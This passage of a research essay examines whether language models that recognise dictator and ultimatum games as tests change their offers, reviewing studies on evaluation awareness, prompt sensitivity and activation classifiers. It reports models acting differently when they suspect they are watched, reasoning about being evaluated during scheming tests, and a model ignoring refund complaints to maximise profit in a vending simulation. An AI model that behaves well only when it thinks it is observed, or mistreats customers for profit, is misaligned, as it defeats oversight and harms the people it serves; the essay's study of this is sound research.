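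Järviniemi and colleagues make a similar point by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more than it would in reality, so the test overestimates misconduct. But if a model realises that the test concerns its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, it may hold back, and the test underestimates misconduct.

If recognising a test could only raise offers, a model's average offer in a game would be an upper limit on its offer in ordinary work with the same payoffs. In the example above, however, the model offers 0.22 on average when it perceives a puzzle in most runs, but 0.3 in ordinary work. A researcher would need to know which purposes the model perceived, and how each one affected its offer, before treating the average as a limit in either direction.

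Low offers are also harder to condemn if the model really thinks it is playing a game, because keeping 100 imaginary points takes nothing from anyone. The DeepMind team notes that Gemini's actions would seem more justifiable if the scenarios had been the puzzles or stories it took them for, just as people may do things in a game or a play that would be wrong elsewhere.

### How the wording of a game could suggest a purpose

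The DeepMind team did not use fairness games, so applying its findings to bargaining is an inference. Small prompt changes show how the same mechanism could work in bargaining.

Suppose a researcher asks a model to divide $100 between itself and Ben, and says nothing else. The model may take this for a test of its fairness, as in the argument from training, and offer Ben half.

If the researcher calls the situation a game, the model may treat keeping the money as acceptable, just as people accept bluffing in poker. It may also look for the correct solution, which for a selfish dictator is to offer 0. But the word "game" could also lead it to copy the people in experiments who gave about a quarter of the money.

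Replacing Ben with "the other player" turns a person who might need the money into an opponent. That should make generosity seem less relevant, but it would also make the prompt look more like the published experiments, including those about fairness.

If the researcher replaces dollars with points, the model could become less generous or more generous. It may infer that it is supposed to get a high score, and keep all the points. It could equally reason that points are worthless, so it loses nothing by giving half away and looks good for doing so.

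Telling a model to maximise its own payoff leaves it much less to guess. A model that follows this instruction offers $0 in the dictator game but might still offer $40 in the ultimatum game to avoid a rejection. A researcher who compared the two games might then mistake obedience for selfishness. The instruction also changes the task, because it gives the model a reason to offer little even if it believes the money is real. A and B would then both be low, and the low offer would not be evidence that the model recognised a test.

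Experiments with other games suggest that such cues can matter. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models stories about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to limit autonomous weapons. Many of the stories were structured as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Others were structured as Chicken, in which mutual refusal is the worst outcome for everyone. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to these stories, the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 14 models.

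The drop was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast showed a rise. When the researchers removed the stories from 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models played the selfish equilibrium about 91 per cent of the time.

The numbers may have had this effect without making the models think of a test. A judge model found test recognition in only 0.34 per cent of the reasoning that Cobben and colleagues sampled. Removing the stories also removed the people whom a selfish choice would harm, which is a reason to cooperate less even in a real situation. These games also involve choosing between two actions rather than dividing a sum.

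*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that wording mattered less in a public goods game, where players choose how much to contribute to a shared fund and free riders benefit while contributing little or nothing. The researchers rewrote the game as a community project in which members invest. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about 94 per cent of its tokens under either description, but the share of free riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that the models' strategic calculations matter more than the phrasing, and o1-mini remained much less cooperative than Llama under both descriptions. Still, a fall of almost 24 points is large enough to change how selfish o1-mini appears.

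### When real work looks like a puzzle

A critic could reply that a model may also treat ordinary work as a puzzle. A company might tell its AI purchasing agent to get the lowest price before a deadline, give it a target and score it on the savings. If the agent treats the negotiation as a puzzle to solve, its hard bargaining affects a real supplier, so researchers shouldn't dismiss the same behaviour in a test as an artefact.

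The DeepMind team accepts much of this. It writes that interpreting a model's behaviour as puzzle-solving does not excuse it, because a model that readily starts solving puzzles in ethically charged tests may do the same in deployment when a situation seems similar. The team claims only that testers should interpret such actions more carefully. Järviniemi and colleagues go further and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. They note that OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic.

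The remaining problem for bargaining is how often each interpretation occurs. Suppose a model offers 0.1 when it treats the task as a puzzle and 0.4 otherwise. If it does so in 80 per cent of bare games, its average offer in those games is 0.16. If it does so in 10 per cent of real negotiations, its average offer in them is 0.37. The critic is right that low offers also occur in real negotiations, but they are much less common there than the bare game suggests.

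When a model treats customers harshly in a simulated business, it can be hard to tell whether it does so because its goal is profit or because it believes nothing is real. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 made record profits in a vending-machine simulation run by Andon Labs, partly by ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRepublic cautions that this does not prove the model would do the same in a live business. According to a news report carried by Radio Royal, researchers at Andon Labs thought an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had probably realised it was in a simulation, but its instructions had also told it to do whatever it takes. A shop owner could give a model the same instruction, so it might treat real customers harshly even if it didn't believe it was in a simulation.

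## The view that there is no fixed fairness preference for a test to distort

Researchers measure the effect of recognising a test against B, the offer a model would make if it suspected nothing. On a more sceptical view, B may not exist, because offers change with the wording, with whether the model plays for itself or advises someone, and with what it recalls of published experiments. Suppose a model can give Ben any part of $1,000, and Ben has no say. It gives him $500 when the money is a bonus, $300 when it is leftover research funds, and nothing when the prompt calls the same choice a game. There may be no correct answer to which of these amounts shows how fair the model really is.

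In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, utility depends only on the two players' payoffs, so a dictator with a fixed fairness preference β should give the same amount under every description that leaves the payoffs unchanged. If a model gives half under one description and nothing under another, the β estimated from its choices depends on the prompt as much as on the model.

The evidence for this view comes from bargaining and other economic games, not from safety evaluations. None of it compares runs where a model recognised a test with runs where it did not, so it is relevant to whether B exists but cannot show the size of A − B.

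### How well behaviour carries over to a new description

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, offer a way to test for a fixed preference. They define behavioural portability as the extent to which a model's behaviour under some descriptions of a problem predicts its behaviour under another description with the same payoffs. They divide every prompt into payoff-relevant features, x, and everything else, z. In the ultimatum game, x includes the stake, the possible offers, the players' roles and the results of accepting or rejecting. The proposer's label, such as "Participant 365" or "Employee 47", is part of z.

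Dong and colleagues used 40 alternative descriptions of each of seven games, produced mainly with ChatGPT. In one version of the dictator game, the model has received a surprise bonus at work. In another, its research project has finished under budget.

They asked each model to divide many different sums, from $250 to $2,000, under every description. They then set one description aside and fitted a straight line to the answers under a sample of the others, predicting the gift from the sum alone. They fitted a second line to the answers under the one set aside. For a sum of $1,000, the first line might predict a gift of $400 and the second a gift of $500. If only the payoffs mattered, the two lines would differ only by chance.

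To compare the lines, Dong and colleagues applied both to answers that neither had been fitted to, all from the description they had set aside. They sorted the predictions into 20 bands and counted how often each band, b, occurred together with each actual gift, a. If P(a, b) is that frequency for the first line and Q(a, b) is the frequency for the second, the total variation distance between them is

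TV = ½ · Σ |P(a, b) − Q(a, b)|

The distance is 0 if the two sets of frequencies are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose there are ten test answers, all for different amounts, and the two lines predict the same band for six of them and different bands for the other four. The distance is then 0.4. For any score between 0 and 1 that depends only on the predicted band and the actual gift, the two lines' averages can differ by at most 0.4. An evaluator can therefore use this limit before choosing a measure of error.

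Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The average distance was 0.525 in the dictator game and 0.480 in the ultimatum game, compared with 0.052 when models chose between two lotteries. Across all seven games, the average distance was highest for Gemma (0.437) and lowest for the smaller Llama (0.308).

Asking the models to write out their reasoning made their behaviour more portable on average, but not in the bargaining games. The table shows the distances in the ultimatum game, calculated from the changes that Dong and colleagues report.

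| Model | Answer only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Average of all four models | 0.44 | 0.53 |

In the dictator game, the average distance rose by only 0.012, although Gemma's rose from about 0.39 to 0.51. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can lead a model to give more weight to the story around the money. Their results for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, were better. These results come from lotteries, a number-guessing game and two-by-two games, so they don't show whether stronger reasoning makes a model's offers more consistent.

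### How large the shifts in offers are

A distance of about 0.5 could reflect a small change in generosity. Suppose a model always offers half in the ultimatum game, where stakes ran from $50,000 to $200,000. Its offers then run from $25,000 to $100,000, and each of the 20 bands is about $3,750 wide. Suppose also that the line from the other descriptions predicts $1,875 too much every time, which is only 1.5 per cent of the average stake. That error is half a band, so about half of the predictions land in a different band and the distance is about 0.5.

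The measure also tends to be higher in games with many possible answers. In the lottery task, a model can only answer A or B, so many test answers are identical. When one prediction leaves a band, another may take its place, and the two changes cancel. In the ultimatum game, nearly every answer may be a different amount, so few changes would cancel. This could explain part of the gap between lotteries and bargaining, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the social stories.

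The loss is smaller on their other measure, the typical size of the prediction error. In the ultimatum game, this error was about 3.6 per cent larger when the line came from other descriptions, the largest loss in any of the seven games. For lotteries, it was 0.3 per cent larger. If the whole loss in the ultimatum game came from a constant shift in offers, that shift would be only about a quarter of the typical error. Dong and colleagues therefore give good evidence that the description matters, but their averages don't show that it turns generous models into selfish ones.

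The descriptions may also differ in ways that matter to a fair person. The basic ultimatum prompt describes the other player as an anonymous participant, while the alternatives describe a collaborator on the work. Many people would offer more to a co-author than to a stranger, because the co-author helped to earn the money. Dong and colleagues prove that a model that always does what its evaluator thinks best must behave identically under all payoff-equivalent descriptions, if only one way of behaving is best. But the proof assumes that the evaluator cares only about the payoffs. A model with a fixed principle of rewarding people for their work could fail the portability test because it applies that principle consistently.

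### When the familiar answer stops paying

A model might also make the same offer under every description because it remembers what people usually do. A researcher can separate memory from a response to the payoffs by changing the payoffs so that the remembered answer is no longer the profitable one. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* with twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

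In his ordinary ultimatum game, the players divide 100 points. In the changed version, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing, so a responder who wants only points should reject anything below 40. People often reject offers below about a third of the total, so a model that follows the human pattern would accept 33 or 37 points and end up with fewer than if it had rejected the offer.

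Bin Tareaf first let each model play both roles, but few proposers offered between 30 and 40 points, the range in which a model answering from memory would respond differently from one weighing payoffs. He therefore gave the responders nine fixed offers from 10 to 50 points and looked for the offer at which each model stopped rejecting.

| What happened to the threshold when rejection paid 40 points | Models |
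|---|---|
| It was where the payoffs required | R1-Distill |
| It rose part of the way | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| It fell | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral (50 to 45) |
| It did not move | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma-2 |
| It appeared for the first time, near the usual human value | Qwen3-32B |
| There was none | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 |

One of the twelve models therefore followed the payoffs, one followed the familiar human pattern, and the other ten did neither cleanly. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, Qwen2.5-7B moved its threshold to 40 points, where accepting and rejecting give the same amount, yet Bin Tareaf counts it as falling short. Other models hardly seemed to respond to the situation. Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers in both versions, including offers of 10 points when rejecting would have given it 40.

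Bin Tareaf interprets Qwen3-32B's threshold in the changed game as a memory of human behaviour. The model rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, although it had no threshold in the ordinary game. But a fixed concern for fairness could produce the same pattern, if the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection. For example, a responder could have α = 0.1 and β = 0.3 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. In the ordinary game, accepting 10 points is worth 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 2 and rejecting is worth 0, so this responder accepts every offer on the schedule. In the changed game, rejecting gives the responder 40 points and the proposer none, which is worth 40 − 0.3 × 40 = 28. The responder therefore rejects 30, which is worth 30 − 0.1 × 40 = 26, and accepts 33, which is worth 33 − 0.1 × 34 = 29.6.

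These weights violate Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, but a model need not share that trait. A researcher could test between the two explanations by awarding 60 points for a rejection. A model relying on a remembered threshold would still reject offers below roughly a third, while one with these weights would reject offers below about 44 points.

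The same model did seem to follow a script in another game. Bin Tareaf changed a repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more points, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds, which lowered its score. Defecting at the end is the textbook advice in the ordinary game, because the other player can no longer retaliate.

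Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside of play, whether they recognised the games. Their answers did not predict any of the behaviour he measured, so a model's ability to name the ultimatum game is weak evidence that it is copying the published results.

Bin Tareaf's findings may not apply to larger models. Only one model set its threshold correctly, and it was also the only one trained to reason. That model was a small copy of a larger system, and it completed only part of the experiments. The findings also concern which offers models accept, while the sceptical view is mainly about the offers they make. As proposers, the twelve models had average offers ranging from 0.20 to 0.60, and only one matched the human average of 0.40 within the margin he had set in advance.

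### Personas, system prompts and small changes of wording

The sceptical view is strongest when a model's behaviour shifts after a change to the prompt that carries no information. Bin Tareaf tested such changes separately from changes in content. When he swapped the order in which the prisoner's dilemma prompt listed the two actions, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. But across the three repeated games in which he could test for significance, only 8 of 71 comparisons involving uninformative changes showed a significant shift. When he changed the content, for instance by giving the models a selfish persona, 56 of 111 comparisons did. Most of the instability was therefore a response to the prompt's content.

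Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, looked for both kinds of change in the dictator game. They wrote ten neutral versions of the request and ran each ten times on eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They then varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request).

Most models usually split the money equally. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, but longer ones from commercial chatbots made several models more generous. DeepSeek's system prompt had this effect on Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, while Claude's did not noticeably change any model's behaviour. None of these prompts changes the game's payoffs. Gemini also gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin", which is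 hard to explain by any view about fairness.

Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek, however, stayed close to an equal split in almost all the variations. If B requires a stable offer, these two models may meet that requirement while Gemini does not. But Einwiller and colleagues suggest that models may favour equal splits because an equal split is a safe answer. If so, a model could give half in every dictator game and still bargain hard over an invoice. They also had each model classify its own answers, so some of the apparent differences in generosity may be errors in reading the split.

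Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, ran 10,000 dictator games on each of ten models, all now old, randomly assigning the model an age, income, personality type and other traits each time. Gifts clustered at nothing and half the money. The traits' effects differed between models. For example, a higher household income went with larger gifts in the Gemma and Llama models and smaller ones in the Phi and Qwen models. Ma found no clear pattern from smaller to larger models within a family.

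This shows that one persona prompt cannot reveal how models in general treat other people. It is weaker evidence against a preference that belongs to the model itself, because the prompt asked the model to play someone else. Ma also analysed only the trials in which a model calculated the payoffs correctly. That left 96 per cent of trials for one Llama model but only 5 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, so the Qwen model's results may be unrepresentative.

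Under Fehr and Schmidt's linear formula, gifts jump from nothing to half as β, the weight a player puts on not being ahead, passes 0.5. If models behave in this way, a prompt could change their gifts completely while barely changing how much they care about being ahead. A large jump in gifts would then mean that the model had a preference but was close to indifferent between giving nothing and giving half.

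Researchers have begun to ask for routine robustness checks. Bin Tareaf cites a 2026 paper by Ye, Cao, Chen and Ferrara, *Stop drawing scientific claims from LLM social simulations without robustness audits*, as finding that the format of a persona can move results by tens of percentage points. In his own audit, he grades claims and counts a result as robust only if it keeps its direction in at least 80 per cent of the variations, in at least three families of models, and does not reverse when the payoffs change. None of his bargaining results met that standard, partly because he ran too few games under each variation to test them properly.

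### Whether differences between developers answer the objection

Models that receive the same prompt behave differently, so their offers and choices are not only products of the prompt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the games that measure cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent. Four of Anthropic's larger models fell between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent. They also offered 40 to 50 per cent in the ultimatum game, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

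Part of the gap in cooperation could come from the opponents. Opus 4.6 faced only fixed strategies, such as copying the other player's last move, while GPT-5 Nano also played against 15 other models and itself. But the two models also responded differently to the same move. After the other player had cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1 per cent. Different opponents can hardly explain a gap that large, so the models themselves must differ.

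A model's developer is a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Anthropic's two smaller models cooperated only about 40 per cent of the time. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent, with large changes from one generation to the next. The study also compared the language of the models' reasoning. Anthropic's models resembled one another, but when they were excluded, models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers.

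How cooperative a model is is also a poor predictor of how it divides money. When the models bargained by each naming a share of a sum, their average demands ranged from 0.32 to 0.51, and the more cooperative models did not demand less. The study's largest and most consistent differences therefore don't concern the kind of fairness that the dictator and ultimatum games measure.

Another difficulty is that every model saw each game in much the same form. The study randomised the options' letters and order, which protects it against the problem that Bin Tareaf found with Qwen3-14B. The planned variations in cover stories, goals and personalities were not run at scale. The larger models played each combination of game and opponent only once.

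Suppose model X offers 0.5 in a bare game and 0.2 in a purchase, while model Y offers 0.3 in the game and 0.4 in the purchase. A researcher could repeat the bare game a thousand times and find X more generous every time, but would be wrong to conclude that X is also more generous in purchases. Stable results in one format show that the models differ in that format. They would answer the objection only if changing the format shifted all models' offers by similar amounts, so that their order stayed the same.

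The evidence from bargaining games gives little reason to expect models to keep the same fairness ranking when the game is described differently. In Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum game, the same repeated request raised some models' offers and lowered another's. In Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games, the same changes affected Gemini's behaviour a great deal and Claude's hardly at all. Researchers could test this by ranking the models under each of many descriptions and checking how often the order changes.

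### Measuring the effect of a test without a single true offer

Even if no single B exists, a researcher can still ask whether recognising a test changes a model's offer in a particular situation. For a situation with description w, the researcher compares A(w), the model's offer when it believes that w is a test, with B(w), its offer when it does not. Suppose a model divides a bonus and offers 0.5 if it suspects a test and 0.4 otherwise. When it negotiates a purchase, it offers 0.3 if it suspects a test and 0.2 otherwise. The model has no single level of fairness, but suspecting a test raises its offer by 0.1 in both cases.

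If suspicion instead raised the bonus offer and lowered the purchase offer, neither result would help predict the other. The researcher would need to measure the effect separately in each kind of work a company planned to use the model for.

A sceptic could still object that a researcher changes the model's belief by changing the prompt, and that the new wording could affect offers whatever the model believes. Even switching between "BTC" and "Bitcoin" changed Gemini's gifts. To show that the belief matters, researchers would have to find that adding a sentence about a test changes offers more than adding sentences of similar length on other subjects.

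## Whether models recognise bargaining games as tests

The error in a model's average offer depends partly on p, the fraction of runs in which the model recognises a test. No published study appears to have measured p for the dictator or ultimatum game. Researchers have measured how often models recognise that exam questions, coding tasks and safety evaluations are tests, and how often they recognise disguised versions of simple games such as noughts and crosses. Anyone estimating p for bargaining games would have to infer it from those results.

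Researchers can check whether a model recognises a test by asking it, reading its written reasoning, or training a classifier on its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Results for the same model can range from high awareness to almost none, depending on the method.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They started with 20 questions, four of them from an earlier study, and chose for each model the combination of up to five that worked best on a sample of the transcripts. A transcript's score is the share of these questions to which the model answers "evaluation".

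AUROC summarises the scores as the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models, each company's newest did best. On transcripts from 13 benchmarks, three of the newest models gave "evaluation" answers more than 83 per cent of the time on average.

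Smaller models are worse at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Only 24 did better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score more than making it larger did.

A model's answer also depends on the question. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work. When asked about their purpose, it almost always said it was to get a task done, but when asked where they came from, it usually said a benchmark. For one of the tasks, building a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, the prompt included a warning that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this as a clear sign of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that people review real work too.

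The wording of a researcher's question to the model could matter even more in a bargaining game. A model might take a dictator game for an economist's simulation of human subjects, which is neither an evaluation of the model nor ordinary work. If a researcher then asked whether this was an evaluation, the model could truthfully answer "no" even though it had recognised an experiment.

Asking a model whether it is being tested can also suggest the idea to it. AUROC partly protects against this, because a question that raises every transcript's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. But AUROC does not give p. To estimate how often a model recognises the dictator game as a test, a researcher needs the raw rate of "evaluation" answers, which a suggestive question inflates. One remedy is to ask the same question about real requests to divide money, such as a manager asking for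 help sharing out a bonus. If the model calls 90 per cent of the games tests but also 60 per cent of the real requests, the 90 per cent is much weaker evidence that it recognises the games.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on test awareness, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

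### Reading the written reasoning

Researchers can look for verbalised awareness, meaning mentions of being tested in the reasoning a model writes while it works, without suggesting a test to the model. Li and colleagues cite an investigation in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs designed to tempt it into scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. These were safety evaluations of particular models, so their rates are a poor guide to how often a model would mention a test while dividing $100.

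In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found far lower rates of test awareness in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to say things they do not believe, and collected three answers to each. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for a model that adapts its behaviour to the test. For every model, at least 93.9 per cent of answers scored 0 and at most 0.2 per cent scored 2 or more.

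These rates may understate how often models recognise a test. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to choose the lower score when in doubt, and they limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), which may have cut some reasoning short. More importantly, a model can recognise a test without writing it down. Li and colleagues report that models that don't reason before answering mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested.

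Many bargaining studies use prompts that leave researchers even less text to check for signs that a model has recognised a test. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* tells models to answer with a whole number and "no extra text or symbols". A model that follows this instruction and has no separate reasoning stage will show no verbalised awareness, even if it has recognised the test.

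Researchers can also overestimate awareness when they rely on written reasoning. A model may raise the possibility of a test, dismiss it, and then act as if the situation were real. Someone who counts every mention of the word "test" as awareness would include that run.

### Training a classifier on internal activations

A classifier can detect a distinction the model never puts into words. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer of the model, they subtracted the activations for the test version from those for the real-use version and averaged the differences:

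v = average of (a_real − a_test)

The result, v, is the direction in which activations move as a prompt becomes more like real use. A new prompt's score is how far its activations point in that direction. In every model, scores from the best layer separated MASK prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, with an AUROC above 0.7, although some other layers did worse than chance.

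The classifier's scores hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if they put the answers in the same order, never exceeded 0.19. This is partly because few answers mentioned a test. Only 6.1 per cent of Olmo3-32B's answers scored above zero for mentioning one, so even a perfect classifier couldn't achieve a correlation much above 0.41. For Nemotron, the figure was 0.17 per cent and the limit is about 0.07. But in four of the six models, directions chosen at random produced correlations at least as high as the classifier's, so the rarity of these answers doesn't fully explain the weak relationship.

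The direction still seems related to tests. When the researchers pushed the activations of four models towards the test side, mentions of being tested increased in three of them. Qwen3-8B's average score rose by about 1.5 points on the four-step scale.

A high AUROC doesn't prove that a classifier has found awareness of a test, because tests tend to look different from ordinary conversation. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to separate a prompt's format from whether it was a test. She trained a classifier in the usual way, on exam questions and real chats, then rewrote real requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The classifier had learned to recognise format, since it labelled 94.5 per cent of these rewritten requests as tests but none of the test prompts written as conversation.

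When she trained a second classifier on tests and real requests in both formats, it mislabelled only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests and identified all the conversational tests. But even this classifier may have relied on subject matter rather than learning what makes something a test, because its conversational tests all came from one dataset and its real requests from another.

Models that answer questions about transcripts can make the same mistake. When Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's prompts, the best AUROC among their open models fell to 0.622, and one Gemma model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

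Plain bargaining games have a rigid format. A classifier might flag a dictator prompt because it asks for a single number in brackets, and miss the same division in a friendly email. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the email had hidden the test, when only the layout had changed.

### Whether a fairness game resembles a safety test

Test recognition changes an offer only if the prompt contains signs of a test, the model notices them, and it acts on what it has noticed. Whether the model notices affects p, and how it acts affects A − B. A small model might miss signs that a larger one notices, and the larger one might still offer half, as it would have done without them.

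Li and colleagues measure how recognisable each benchmark is and how well each model recognises tests, but not whether models act on that recognition. A different team, led by Changling Li, studied that link in *Decomposing and Measuring Evaluation Awareness* (2026). According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), that team found that recognising a test is distinct from tending to act on it, and that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. Garg and colleagues don't specify whether "more sensitive" means that models notice safety tests more often or react to them more strongly. If models notice them more often, p would be higher for games that look like safety tests.

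A dictator game resembles both a test of values and a test of capability. It measures how the model treats someone who can't object, which a model trained to behave well may associate with tests of its values. But it contains nothing dangerous or forbidden, and it is as short and tidy as a maths exam problem. The ultimatum game is closer to a capability test, since a good proposer must work out what the responder will accept.

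The prompt's wording can affect whether a model recognises a test. *BehaviorBench* (2026) begins its prompts for both games with the sentence "You are a player who is playing an economics game." A model that reads this doesn't have to infer that it is in a game, and it may think of economics before ethics. The prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* call the model a decision maker or a proposer and never mention a game. If models are more alert to tests of their values than to economics games, they could recognise a test more often with the second wording, even though it reveals less.

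Neither of Devbunova's classifiers labelled any of 920 prompts from safety datasets as a test. This is most likely because the prompts looked like ordinary requests and the classifiers had seen no safety tests in training. A researcher who used such a classifier on a dictator game would therefore learn little about whether the model recognised the game as a test of its values.

### How often models name a disguised game

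Researchers often try to keep models from recognising a game by removing its name and rewriting the situation. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, checked how well this works for noughts and crosses. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four disguised versions of the game with the same possible moves and outcomes.

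The mildest disguise of tic-tac-toe leaves out the game's name and replaces the marks X and O with B and W. In the second version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the nine numbers fit into a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. The third version adds 5 to every number, which makes the winning total 30. The last version turns the number game into a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

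The table shows how often summaries of the models' reasoning named noughts and crosses. Each model contributed about 400 summaries per version, and the averages give every model equal weight.

| Disguise | Lowest model | Average | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New marks, no name | 36% | 78% | 100% |
| Numbers adding up to 15 | 58% | 86% | 100% |
| Numbers adding up to 30 | 26% | 49% | 83% |
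| River-crossing story | 19% | 66% | 98% |

Even when a story disguised the game, six of the nine models named it in more than 70 per cent of their summaries. The models also recognised disguised versions of Nim, a game in which players take stones from piles. When Rada and Lisý reversed the rules so that players added stones, the models still named Nim in 71 to 99 per cent of summaries.

Three models named noughts and crosses much more often in the river-crossing story than in the mildest disguise. GPT-5 mini's rate, for example, rose from 36 to 86 per cent. The story is probably no easier to recognise than a three-by-three board. More likely, the model recognised the game in both versions but named it more often in the story because the name helped it work out an unfamiliar puzzle. Rada and Lisý therefore treat all their rates as lower bounds on recognition.

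Bargaining games may be easier to disguise than board games. Few other situations have the exact structure of noughts and crosses, but people often make take-it-or-leave-it offers, and managers divide bonuses among staff who have no say. A model can also divide a bonus without working out which game the task resembles, so it has less reason to identify the game. This suggests that a model would name a disguised ultimatum game less often than a disguised board game, though a model trained on hundreds of papers about the ultimatum game might still recognise it.

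The rates that Rada and Lisý report also measure how often models recognise the game, rather than how often they recognise that they are being tested. A disguise that hides the ultimatum game completely could still leave other signs of a test.

### What can be inferred about the dictator and ultimatum games

Li and colleagues drew their test transcripts from 29 benchmarks, which include questions about moral reasoning and discrimination but no bargaining game. The methods would work on games, however. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) splits a model's reasoning in repeated games into sentences, asks multiple-choice questions along the way, and uses the activations to read the model's beliefs about how the game is going. A researcher could add a question about why the model thinks it was given the game.

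*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) mentions a 2024 study in which models became more generous in both games when told that a third party would observe their choices. Experiments like this don't show how often models would suspect an observer if they weren't told about one.

The closest measurement comes from Cobben and colleagues' high-stakes stories, where a judge model found test recognition in 0.34 per cent of the models' reasoning. That figure covers only what the models wrote down, and the stories included a reason to choose, which a bare dictator game lacks.

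A strong recent model would probably label most bare dictator games as tests if asked directly. Such models recognise most standard benchmarks when asked, and a request to divide $100 with an unnamed player looks even less like real work than many benchmarks do. It is much harder to guess how often the same model would recognise the game as a test without being asked.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how much recognising a test changes the offer. In an invented example, a model plays 1,000 dictator games and offers 0.4 on average. Its reasoning mentions a test in 5 games, but when a researcher shows it the transcripts afterwards, it calls 900 of them tests. If these figures are lower and upper bounds, p, the share of games the model recognises as tests, lies between 0.005 and 0.9. If recognition raises the offer by 0.2, the average overstates the model's offer when it suspects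 nothing by between 0.001 and 0.18, so that offer lies between 0.22 and almost 0.4. If recognition raises the offer by only 0.02, the error is at most 0.018, and the uncertainty about p matters little.

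## What happens to offers when the game is disguised

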